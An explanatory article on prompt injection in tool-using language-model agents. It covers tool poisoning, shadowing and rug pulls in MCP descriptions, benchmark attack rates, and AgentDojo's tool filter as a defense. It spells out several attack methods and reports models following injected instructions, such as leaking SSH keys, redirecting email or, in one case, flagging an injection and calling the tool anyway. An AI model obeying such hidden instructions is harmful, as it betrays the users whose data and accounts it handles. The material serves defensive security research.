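# Narrowing Tool Selection to Reduce Prompt Injection in Language-Model Agents

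## How tools reach a language model and how injections use them

A language model on its own only produces text. A language-model agent is a program that connects the model to tools and carries out the tool calls the model writes. Tools are functions that, for example, read a mailbox, query a database or pay an invoice. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone other than the user gets instructions into the text the model reads, and the agent acts on them. Developers commonly give the model a description of every tool the agent has with every request, whatever the user asked for. This helps an attacker, who may have written any of those descriptions and may be able to trigger any of the tools with an injected instruction. Narrowing tool selection means showing the model only the tools its current task needs.

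Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an email agent that must summarize a message but doesn't need tools to send, forward or delete mail. A version of that agent might have three tools, `read_email`, `send_email` and `delete_email`. It needs only `read_email` to write the summary. The other two are high-risk tools because they change something outside the agent. A sent message can't be recalled, and a deleted one may be permanently lost.

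### The agent loop

The model never runs a tool itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, it emits a structured request, and ordinary code carries the request out. When the tools run in the developer's own software, the email task goes like this:

1. The software sends the model the user's message along with the schemas of all three tools.
2. The model returns a call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments: `read_email`, with the identifier of the message.
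3. The software runs the function and gets the text of the email.
4. The software sends a second request, which contains the user's message, the model's call, the text of the email and the three schemas again.
5. The model returns either the summary or another call. If it returns a call, the software goes back to step 3.

A tool schema is the name, description and parameter list by which the software presents a tool to the model. In the format that Anthropic's *Define tools* lays down, a schema for `send_email` could look like this:

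```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email from the user's account.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {"type": "string", "description": "Recipient's address"},
      "body": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The model doesn't see the code behind the function, so it relies mostly on the schema. Real descriptions are longer than this one. Anthropic recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, including when to use the tool and when not to, and calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work. The description field therefore holds free text meant to steer the model.

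The position of a tool definition in the prompt matters too. Anthropic's interface puts tool definitions in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for OpenAI's models. A schema written by a stranger therefore sits next to the developer's instructions, whereas the text of an email arrives later, labeled as the result of a tool call.

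The software repeats the schemas in step 4 because the interface is stateless, so the server carries nothing over from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time, and the example code in Anthropic's *Tutorial* includes the same list of tools in the second request as in the first.

Both companies now offer ways to avoid part of this. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps a conversation's messages for a few minutes. OpenAI can store a conversation, including tool calls and results, though its *Conversation state* warns that customers still pay for the earlier input each time. Stored conversations do not seem to include the tool list. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Tools Not Working After First Turn When Using previous_response_id*, a developer reported that the model stopped calling tools after the first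 turn. The reply was that the list must be sent with every call. This is not official documentation, but it fits what the developer saw.

Resending the list costs money because schemas count as input, but it also makes narrowing possible, since the software can send a different list with each request. In the forum reply's example, an agent might withhold a tool for booking appointments until it has called the one that checks which appointments are free. OpenAI recommends short lists for accuracy alone, and suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

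### The Model Context Protocol

A developer who writes every tool also writes every schema, and can trust the schemas as much as the rest of the program. That trust is less justified with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because many of the servers that provide tools come from third parties. MCP is an open standard by which these servers describe their tools to agents and receive calls. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems.

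The agent's software (the client) communicates with a tool server mainly through two messages. With `tools/list`, the client asks what tools the server offers, and the server returns a name, a description and an input schema for each. With `tools/call`, the client asks the server to run one of them. Beretta, Carlock and Pease trace a request in *MCP Tools*. The client fetches the list and passes it to the model with the user's prompt. The model returns a call, which some clients show to the user for approval. The server runs the function, and the client sends the result back to the model, which uses it to write an answer. This is the same loop as before, except that someone else wrote the schemas. Beretta and colleagues add that many people install servers straight from public repositories with little review.

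The draft specification of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. A server's assurance that a tool is harmless is therefore a poor basis for deciding which tools are dangerous, so someone on the agent's side has to decide.

The Model Context Protocol became stateless on 28 July 2026. The release ended sessions between client and server and added caching for tool lists, with a stated lifetime for each list (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Caching lets the client reuse a list without fetching it from the server again, but the client must still include the tool schemas in each request for the model to use them.

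### What the model reads and what it can set off

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, instead of typing them to the agent. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues and names three sources of malicious text: tool descriptions, external content that a tool processes, and tool outputs.

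Suppose the email in the example contains a sentence telling the agent to send the user's other messages to an outside address. The first request to the model doesn't include this sentence, but the second, made after step 3, includes both the sentence and the schema of `send_email`. If the model follows the instruction, it returns a call with a valid tool name and well-formed arguments, and nothing in the loop distinguishes that call from one the user wanted. Iyer and Babu object to leaving the sending tool visible to the model because the whole defense then depends on the model refusing to follow the injected instruction.

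The injection surface therefore consists of the untrusted text that the model reads, including tool schemas, and the set of tools that an injected instruction could make it call. Narrowing acts on both, but in different ways, and a measure that shrinks one can leave the other unchanged.

The schemas belong to the first part because an attacker can write them. Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection placed in a tool's own schema. It works even if the agent never calls the tool because, as Beretta and colleagues point out, a description can change how the model uses another tool. Suppose `delete_email` comes from a malicious server and its description tells the model to forward whatever it reads. Removing `delete_email` from the request removes that text, but an instruction in the body of an email can still get the model to call `send_email`. If the developer instead removes `send_email`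 and the software refuses to run it, neither the email nor the poisoned description can get anything sent. The poisoned description stays in the prompt, however, and can push the model to delete mail.

Some injections work without a high-risk tool. For example, an email can cause the agent to report a false deadline in its summary even if `read_email` is its only tool. Tool selection can't prevent this, because the agent needs `read_email` to do the task.

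### Hidden tools that still run

The visible set consists of the tools whose full schemas are in the model's context at a given step. The callable set consists of the tools that the surrounding software will execute if the model calls them at that step. The two sets often differ because different pieces of code determine them.

In the sample code in OpenAI's guide, the tools listed in a request can differ from the functions the program will run. The code matches the name in the model's call to a function in the program. `get_weather` runs one function, `send_email` runs another, and any unknown name raises an error. The code doesn't check whether the latest request listed the tool. That is fine for a demonstration, but if a developer deletes `send_email` from the list and leaves the matching code alone, the program will still run the function if the model calls it.

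To exploit this, an attacker needs the model to write a call to a tool it has no schema for. The injected text can supply the tool's name and arguments, so the missing schema makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. According to *Takedown* (2025), which examines attacks on coding agents, the tool-calling interfaces built into models do some basic validation to block calls to unavailable tools, but if an attacker bypasses these checks, the agent may run tools the user never meant to expose.

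The sets can also differ in the other direction. OpenAI offers a setting called `allowed_tools`, which restricts the model's calls to a subset of the listed tools while the list itself stays unchanged. The reason is cost: an unchanged list lets the developer keep the savings from prompt caching, which makes repeated input cheaper. For security this is half a measure. The model can't call the excluded tools, but it still reads their schemas, and any poison in them. For the summarizing agent and its `send_email` tool, the possibilities are these:

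| | The software would run `send_email` | The software refuses `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| **Schema in the model's context** | Its text can steer the model, and an injection can get mail sent | Its text can steer the model, but no mail goes out |
| **Schema absent** | Its text has no effect, but a call by name still sends mail | Its text has no effect, and no mail goes out |

Only the bottom right cell closes both parts of the injection surface for that tool, and reaching it requires a check outside the model at the moment of the call. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes such a check in an MCP gateway, software that sits between an agent and many MCP servers and can choose which tools the agent sees. The gateway works out which tools a caller may use when it builds the catalog for the model. When a call arrives, it works them out again instead of relying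 on the tool name the model sent, and rejects any call to a tool outside that set. The check is sound, but the list it enforces is wider than the task requires because permission depends on who the caller is, not on the task. An employee entitled to send mail would have `send_email` in both sets even when asking for a summary.

The July 2026 version of MCP makes these checks easier to build because it puts the tool's name in a header of the web request, where a gateway can read it without parsing the message. The gateway's operator still has to decide which tool names to block.

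Researchers who study narrowing assume enforcement more often than they examine it. Iyer and Babu explicitly assume in their threat model that the serving software treats the visible tools as the only callable ones, so nobody can invoke an absent tool by name or through a malformed call. They also contrast narrowing, which limits what the model can attempt, with guardrails, which allow or block actions it has already attempted. This distinction holds for the model's input but is weaker at execution, because a tool is unavailable only if something refuses the call.

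### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The case for narrowing draws on two older ideas in computer security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a component should hold only the authority its current task requires. In 1988, Hardy described the confused deputy, a correctly working program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority. Iyer and Babu call language-model agents confused deputies by construction, because the agents act on natural-language instructions that may come from an adversary. In the email example, the sender has no access to the user's account but uses the agent's access through the injected sentence.

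Least privilege removes authority the agent doesn't need during a task, but it doesn't make the agent better at telling whose instructions it is following. If the user asks for a reply to the message instead of a summary, the agent needs `send_email` and is as easy to confuse as before. Narrowing should therefore help most when the user's task and the attacker's goal need different tools.

### Measuring protection and its cost

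Withholding a tool that the task requires can also make the agent fail, which Betser and colleagues call insufficient agency. They call it excessive agency when an agent holds tools it has no use for. An evaluation needs more than one metric to measure both failures.

The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attack trials in which the agent still completes the user's task correctly. Betser and colleagues report all three kinds of measure on AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

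Suppose a tester gives the email agent 100 clean messages and 100 with injections. The agent summarizes 90 of the clean messages correctly, so its benign utility is 90%. On the 100 with injections, it sends mail to the attacker 30 times and produces a correct summary 80 times, so the attack success rate is 30% and utility under attack is 80%. These two rates add up to more than 100% because the agent does both in at least ten trials. In those trials, the correct summary would give the user no reason to suspect an attack.

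An agent with no tools would have a success rate of zero on any attack that needs a tool call, but it also could not complete user tasks that need tools. A low attack success rate therefore means little without the agent's benign utility. It also means little without a baseline, because a model that refuses most injections will score well even with every tool available. The effect of narrowing is the difference between the same model's results with and without it on the same attacks.

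## Poisoned tool descriptions

Invariant Labs, a small AI security company, named tool poisoning on 1 April 2025, when it showed that a tool for adding numbers could redirect a user's email. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports two tests on Cursor, a coding agent that connects to MCP servers. Both tests used a malicious server whose only visible tool was the one for adding numbers.

In the first test, the tool's description included instructions to read the user's private files and pass their contents in a spare parameter. Cursor followed them and leaked a configuration file and SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other machines. It asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box hid the part of the input that contained the key. This version works only if the agent calls the malicious tool, so someone who never asked Cursor to add numbers would probably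 have been safe.

The second test removed that dependency. Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email, and rewrote the addition tool's description to include a false rule about where email must go. When the user asked for an email to a named person, Cursor sent it to the attacker instead. The change was visible only in the call's arguments. Invariant Labs uses the term "shadowing" for attacks in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. Shadowing works because the model reads all the schemas together, and nothing stops one server's descriptions from including rules for another server's tools.

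*Jumping the line*, published the same month by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains why the usual safeguards miss this. A server's tool descriptions enter the model's context as soon as the client connects, so the attack is in place before the user has any tool call to approve. The firm wrote a description claiming that the user's operating system needed a certain prefix on every command, but the prefix opened the user's home directory to everyone on the machine. The clients the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

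MCP expects the user to consent to each tool call, but this fails here because the harmful call goes to a tool the user trusts. MCP also keeps servers apart, but a malicious server doesn't need a connection to the trusted one if the model follows its instructions when calling the trusted server's tools. Trail of Bits adds that many coding agents let users turn off approval for commands, and that people tend to ask for help in areas where they couldn't spot a bad command.

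The firm recommends, among other things, disabling servers the user doesn't actively need, which is the crudest form of narrowing. This would have worked in the email test, because the false rule would never have reached the model if Cursor had been given only the email tool's schema.

### Changes after approval

A user who reads every description before installing a server is still exposed, because the server can send a different description later. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to malicious updates of software packages.

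Microsoft (2026) described a corporate version of this attack on 30 June. A finance team builds an agent with access to a vendor database, Outlook and a third-party server that checks suppliers' bank details. The team approves the server without a separate security review. A later update changes only the tool's description, which now includes an instruction to summarize the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach the summary to the agent's next check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary to the server, which returns a plausible answer. Each step is within the agent's permissions. The scenario is illustrative. Microsoft writes that attackers used such techniques against enterprise agents in 2026, but gives no details of any affected organization.

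Microsoft advises companies to turn off the "Allow all" setting, to enable only the tools an agent needs, and to review a changed description as carefully as a changed system prompt. Enabling only the needed tools would help less than it seems to in this scenario, because a selector would probably keep the poisoned tool for checking suppliers. The selector might still withhold access to unpaid invoices if the vendor database offers that as a separate tool.

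The more direct remedy is to store a fingerprint of each approved schema and reject the tool if the schema changes, but hardly anyone seems to have built this in. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, inspected the code of eleven popular agent frameworks and found none that compares a tool's description with the version it received earlier. They made five disclosures of problems of this kind to four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of the MCP software kit replied that the host application was responsible for protecting against rug pulls and should review tool calls. Microsoft rejected a report about its AutoGen framework because AutoGen's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. That reason is hard to reconcile with the June post, in which Microsoft tells customers to treat every MCP server as part of their supply chain.

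WebMCP, a new protocol, lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent. Any script on the page, such as an advertiser's, can add or replace these tools while the agent is working. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) registered a malicious tool under a trusted tool's name before the real one could load. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the malicious tool in every run. The attack stopped working once the software tied each tool name to the source that had first registered it. A selector that picks tools by name alone would have the same weakness, even if its list were short.

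### Fields other than the description

The description is the obvious place for an injection, but the model reads the rest of the schema too. Kosman (2025), in *Poison everywhere*, put malicious text into four other fields and watched what Cursor did:

- In a parameter's type, the text made the schema invalid, and Cursor rejected the tool.
- In the list of required parameters, it influenced the model, but Cursor refused the resulting call because it contained an unknown parameter.
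- In an extra field that isn't part of the standard schema, it worked.
- In the name of a parameter, it worked as well, with every other field clean.

Kosman, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, calls this full-schema poisoning. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of MCP threats, adds parameter titles and default values to the list. The two failures depended on Cursor's own validation, so a client with looser checks might let both through.

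Lee and colleagues tested fields separately on their three models, and counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and sent it task data. A poisoned description alone succeeded in 93% of runs on average. Text in the parameter descriptions alone succeeded every time on Gemini and never on the other two. Setting the read-only hint, an annotation declaring that a tool changes nothing, to true succeeded in 87% of runs with no malicious instructions in the description. That result may not be due to the hint alone, because the tool with the hint had a name suggesting a compliance step, which can attract calls by itself, while the harmless control tool had a neutral name. In a broader test over four tasks, a tool relying on the hint averaged only 6% success.

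*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) counted the fields in 1,856 real MCP tools. All had a description, but only 325 had annotations and 160 had a title. A client could therefore strip titles, annotations and non-standard fields before they reach the model, and most tools would lose nothing. It can't strip descriptions or parameter names, because the model needs them to use the tool. Leaving out the whole tool removes every field, including any that nobody has thought to scan.

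A tool with a harmless schema can still be unsafe. Kosman also built one that returned a fake error message with a request for a private key. This is ordinary indirect injection through a tool's output, and hiding other tools' descriptions doesn't prevent it.

### How often models comply

A few demonstrations on one or two clients don't show how often tool poisoning succeeds. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark for tool poisoning, built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. For each case, language models drafted a poisoned tool and an innocent user request, and the researchers checked that one of the server's real tools could carry out the attack. The paper reports 1,348 malicious cases, although its counts by attack type add up to 1,497.

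In each trial, the model receives the poisoned tool's description along with the server's legitimate tools and the user's request, then writes a tool call. The attack succeeds only if the model uses a legitimate tool for the malicious action. A call to the poisoned tool itself counts as a failed attack. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so the benchmark understates how often a poisoned description affects the model.

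The cases follow three patterns. In one, a tool that looks useful, such as a clock, requires an unrelated action before it will work, and this succeeded 36.7% of the time on average. In another, a tool presented as a background check attaches a harmful rule to other operations (26.7%). The most effective pattern, at 46.7%, keeps the call the user intended but changes an argument, such as the recipient of an email. Restricting which tools the agent can call does not stop this last pattern, because the agent needs the email tool to do what the user asked, so the poisoned description has to be kept out of the model's context.

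Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (70.9%), Phi-4 (70.2%) and GPT-4o-mini (61.8%). The rate was 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 14.9% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Models rarely recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the poisoned text.

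Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to exploit, because the attack relies on their skill at following instructions. Their best evidence is Qwen3, a family of models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on and off:

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
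| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the attack's success rate by at least 22 percentage points at every model size. The effect of model size is much less clear. Both with and without reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model was safer than the 8-billion one, and the largest model was safer than the 32-billion one.

Wang and colleagues moved injections from the tool outputs of InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, into tool descriptions, and almost none of them worked on Qwen3-8B. This is probably because an instruction in a tool's output arrives just as the model is deciding what to do next, whereas one in a description has to specify when it applies. Results on AgentDojo, which also places its injections in tool outputs, are therefore weak evidence about poisoned descriptions.

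### Results on 2026 models

MCPTox records the calls that models write but doesn't run them. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli ran the calls in their tests, which covered 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (the eleven frameworks plus OpenAI's interface used directly). Each agent had a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests, a malicious server, and a planted secret for the attack to steal. A separate web server recorded whether anything arrived.

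Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that produced a verdict. The secret reached the recording server in only 255 trials (2.8%), partly because of the setup. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent sent the attacker's address to a tool on the malicious server, and that tool logged the call without forwarding anything. Unlike in MCPTox, calling a malicious tool can count as success here.

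The attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 12.4% against GPT-5.5, but 44.1% against Llama 4 Maverick and 49.7% against Amazon Nova Pro. The rates for Anthropic's newer models were far below the 12% to 15% for its previous generation, which counts against any general rule that more capable models are easier to poison. Mistral's rate, however, rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli think the effort each company puts into alignment is the most plausible explanation for the differences. The results are consistent with that, but their experiment can't confirm it.

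A low score here doesn't mean a model is immune. The scenarios use published techniques, so newer models may have seen similar attacks in training. Every model also faced the same scenarios, with no attacks adapted to get past a particular model. Results can vary widely between tests. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the worst results in MCPTox, at 70.9%, and one of the best here, at 3.6%. In four of the ten trials where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it pointed out the prompt injection and then made the call anyway. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the agents did their tasks without an attack.

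Framework choice mattered much less. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the twelve setups, and none inspected descriptions for malicious content. Pydantic AI had a lower attack success rate (16.6%) because it rejects duplicate tool names, which some of the attacks relied on. The client application around the model can matter more. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* tested seven clients in 2026. Claude Desktop refused its file-reading attack outright, while Gemini CLI and Claude Code gave only partial protection.

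Shaikh and Montaruli also tried scanning tool descriptions instead of hiding tools. A simple scanner for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusual length caught 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they named a related tool, as good documentation often does. Scanning is worth having, but it missed more than half of the scenarios.

### How many descriptions an agent reads

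Individual MCP servers usually offer few tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, about nine each, and *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) found that most servers expose fewer than ten. An agent gets a large catalog mainly by connecting to many servers, which means trusting many authors.

Those counts come from systematic surveys, but the figures for how much text the tools add come only from practitioners and don't agree well. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Anthropic, five servers with 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation begins, or roughly 950 per tool. GitHub's server accounts for 35 of the tools and 26,000 of the tokens, while Slack's 11 tools use 21,000. Anthropic also reports seeing tool definitions take up 134,000 tokens internally. But the documentation for Anthropic's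 tool search puts 50 tools at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, and a developer post by Microsoft (2026) suggests 2,000 for a server with eight tools, or 250 each.

*Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026), which proposes filtering tools by their similarity to the request, models an enterprise agent with 120 tools at 395 tokens each, or about 47,000 tokens per request. The tool count is an assumption rather than a measured average, though it is plausible for an agent connected to a dozen or so servers. The 395-token figure is also an assumption, and it falls within a range that the paper describes as a community heuristic.

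### The chance of reading a poisoned description

Suppose an agent has 120 tools and each description has a 1% chance of being poisoned, independently of the others. A single description is clean with probability 0.99, so all 120 are clean with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 120 times, which is about 0.30. In general, if each of *n* visible descriptions is poisoned with probability *p*, the chance that the model sees at least one poisoned description is

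1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, this gives about 70% for 120 tools and about 10% for 10 tools. Showing the agent 10 tools instead of 120 would cut its exposure on a given request by a factor of seven.

The 1% is invented, and the available counts are not enough to determine the real rate. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from four registries and found only 18 servers with suspicious tool metadata, some of them teaching examples. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tool-poisoning findings on 47 of 414 internet-facing servers, or 11%. The two papers used different detectors on different populations, and both counted servers, not individual tools. If one tool on each of the 18 suspicious servers were poisoned, *p* would be about 0.06%, and the exposure would be 7% for 120 tools and 0.6% for 10.

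The calculation also assumes that the selector is no more likely to pick poisoned tools than clean ones, but attackers have an incentive to write descriptions that get selected. If each of the ten chosen tools had a 5% chance of being poisoned, the exposure would be 40% instead of 10%. In the worst case, the selector picks a poisoned tool whenever the catalog contains one, and the exposure stays at 70% no matter how short the list is.

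Independence is doubtful too, because whoever controls a server controls all its descriptions. Suppose the 120 tools come from 12 servers with ten tools each, and each server has a 1% chance of being malicious, in which case all its tools are poisoned. The figures change considerably:

| Tools shown to the model | Poisoned independently | Poisoned by server |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 | 70% | 11% |
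| 10, each from a different server | 10% | 10% |
| 10, all from one server | 10% | 1% |

If attackers poison whole servers rather than individual tools, a selector that takes one tool from each of ten servers provides almost no protection. The number of authors whose text the model reads then matters more than the number of tools, which supports Trail of Bits' advice to disconnect whole servers.

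The benefit per request also doesn't carry over to a full day's work. An agent that handles 12 tasks with a different ten tools each time will have read all 120 descriptions by the end, so its chance of having read a poisoned one is again 70% under the original assumptions. But each poisoned description would have been present for only one task instead of all 12, and the agent would have had fewer other tools to misuse during that task.

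An attack succeeds only if the model follows the poisoned description after reading it. If a model follows half of the poisoned descriptions it reads, cutting exposure from 70% to 10% lowers the chance of a successful attack from roughly 35% to 5%, assuming one poisoned description per request. For a model that follows 2%, the same cut lowers the chance from 1.4% to 0.2%. But a short list doesn't seem to make a model less likely to follow a poisoned description that gets onto it. The servers in MCPTox had about eight real tools each on average, and Shaikh and Montaruli's legitimate server had five, so the high success rates in both studies came from agents that already had few tools to choose from.

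## Choosing tools before reading untrusted data: AgentDojo's tool filter

A short tool list protects an agent only if the attacker can't influence what goes on it. One way to ensure this is to draw up the list before the agent reads any outside data. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version, which they called the tool filter, as one of four defenses in *AgentDojo*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of the same name. Researchers have since rerun it many times as a baseline for their own defenses. It consistently blocks most attacks in these reruns, but the number of user tasks that still get done varies widely.

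### The AgentDojo benchmark

AgentDojo simulates four environments in which an agent works for a user:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

User tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as emailing the user's security code to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task from the same environment. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which gives 240 attack cases, and there are 629 across all environments.

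The tools act on simulated data, such as an inbox and a calendar, which makes up the environment's state. Each user task has a short program that checks whether the agent did the task by comparing the state before and after the run and reading the agent's answer. Each injection task has a similar program for the attacker's goal. Some other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Their measure of utility under attack counts a run only if the agent completes the user's task without any side effects that the attacker wanted, so a correct summary doesn't count if the agent also leaked the mailbox.

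Each user task also comes with a sequence of tool calls that solves it, so the benchmark can place the injection in data the agent will read. In the main attack, the injected text is written as an important message from the user, with the model's name and a request to do the attacker's task before the original one. Injections appear only in tool outputs, not in tool schemas.

### How the filter works

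The filter adds one model call to the start of the agent loop:

1. The software sends the model the user's request and the environment's full tool list, with an instruction to name only the tools that are relevant to the task.
2. The model replies with a list of tool names, separated by commas.
3. The software removes every other tool.
4. The agent starts work with the tools that remain, and reads outside data for the first time.

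*MELON* (2025), which compares the filter with its own defense, describes the list as a whitelist that prevents the agent from using any other tool. The filter therefore limits which tools the agent can call as well as which it can see. For the request to summarize an email, a good list would contain only `read_email`.

The tools are chosen before the agent reads the mailbox because an injection could also influence that choice. If the agent read the mailbox first, the malicious email could include a claim that a proper summary requires `send_email`, which could lead the model to put that tool on the list. With the filter, the model makes the list using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and the list is final before the model reads the email. The injection may still get the model to attempt to send mail, but it cannot restore the tool, however it is worded. Defenses that only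 instruct the model to be careful leave the tool available, and a more persuasive injection may overcome the instruction.

The argument assumes that strangers didn't write the tool descriptions. That holds in AgentDojo, but often not for an agent connected to MCP servers. *Les Dissonances* (2025), which studies malicious tools planted among an agent's legitimate ones, tried the filter with AgentDojo's prompt. The filter removed many of the malicious tools and was the most effective defense tested. The researchers then added a sentence to the malicious descriptions saying the tool was helpful and necessary for a certain kind of task. With that sentence added, the attack succeeded about as often as it did with no filter.

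The model that makes the list also has to read every tool description in the catalog, so the filter doesn't reduce the number of authors whose text reaches a model. It does limit the damage a poisoned description can do at that point, because the software uses the model's reply only as a list of names. The description can distort the list but can't directly get a tool called.

A poisoned description is much less effective against the filter when it isn't written with a tool selector in mind. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes checks on the arguments of each call, ran the filter on 150 cases from MCPTox, the benchmark for poisoned tool descriptions. Attack success fell from 38.1% to 10.1% with Qwen3-max and from 42.3% to 12.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. In MCPTox, a legitimate tool can do what the user asked and the poisoned tool is usually irrelevant to the request, so the model probably has good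 reason to leave the poisoned tool off the list.

### The 2024 result

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the defenses on GPT-4o. Without a defense, the attack succeeded in 47.69% of cases (95% confidence interval ±3.90 percentage points), benign utility was 69.00% (±3.61), and utility under attack was 50.08% (±3.91). The filter lowered attack success to 7.5%, from 300 of the 629 cases to about 47, and raised utility under attack to 56.28% (±3.9).

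Another table in the same appendix gives the undefended attack success rate as 57.7%, probably a misprint for 47.7%. The same table gives 57.55% for an attacker who uses the best of four injections on each task, and an attacker limited to one of the four can't do better than that. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) also counts 300 successes in AgentDojo's published logs, which is 47.7%.

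The tool filter's result looks even better next to the other defenses in the 2024 paper. A classifier trained to detect injections had about the same attack success rate as the filter, 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that utility under attack fell to 21.14%. Repeating the user's request after every tool call gave the best utility under attack, 67.25%, but 27.82% of attacks succeeded.

The published confidence intervals are too narrow, especially for benign utility. A benign utility of 69.00% matches 434 successes out of 629, but no whole number of successes out of the 97 user tasks rounds to that figure. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore seem to have counted each user task once for every attack paired with it and treated the 629 results as independent. With 97 tasks, the interval would be about nine percentage points either way.

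Shavit, who works at the security company Silverfort, rescored the published logs on 76 of the tasks and resampled whole tasks to get the intervals. The filter's attack success rate was 6.5% (interval 4.0% to 9.3%), compared with 45.7% with no defense. Benign utility was 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without it, a difference of two tasks, so the filter did not measurably reduce this version of GPT-4o's utility. *RTBAS* (2025), which tests ways of tracking untrusted data through an agent, also found that the filter slightly increased utility when there was no attack.

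### Read-only tasks and the 17% overlap

Debenedetti and colleagues say the filter works because many user tasks only require reading data, whereas the attacker's task requires a write action, such as sending an email or making a payment. The tools selected for a read-only task therefore don't include the ones the attacker needs.

In 17% of the attack cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack. For example, a bill that the user wants paid can contain an injection that gives a different account number.

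ToolFence recounts the overlap by comparing the tool calls that solve each user task with those that carry out each attack. In 524 of the 629 pairs, the attack needs at least one tool that the user's task doesn't. In 85 pairs, it needs only tools the user's task already uses. The other 20 are ambiguous because the attack involves no comparable tool call. It makes sense to count these as overlap too, since an attack that needs no particular tool can succeed with any tool list. That brings the total to 105 pairs, or 16.7%, which matches the 2024 figure.

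The overlap gives a rough idea of how well any filter of this kind could do. Suppose the model always listed exactly the tools that the user's task requires. Attacks could then succeed only in the overlapping 17% of cases. If they succeeded there as often as they did across the whole benchmark without a defense, the attack success rate would be

0.17 × 47.7% ≈ 8.1%

The measured rate was 7.5%, which suggests that GPT-4o chose its tools about as well as the benchmark allowed. The calculation assumes that attacks in the overlap are as difficult as the rest, which may be wrong. A much lower rate would have to come from something other than accurate selection, such as a model that resists injections, checks on the arguments of each call, or a filter that removes tools the user needs.

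### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

The filter also fails when the result of one tool call determines which tool the agent needs next. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The model can't know from that request whether the list will require an email, a payment or a calendar entry. If it chooses only the tool for fetching web pages, the agent can read the list but can't do any of the tasks on it.

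AgentDojo contains few such requests. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 57 user tasks in the banking, Slack and travel environments by how much the user leaves to outside content. In 17 tasks, the request specifies everything. In 36, it names the action but leaves a detail, such as the amount of a bill, to be looked up. Only 4 leave the action itself open. A model can choose the tools for most tasks in the first two groups from the request alone, so the benchmark's utility figures make the filter look better than it would on a set with more open-ended requests.

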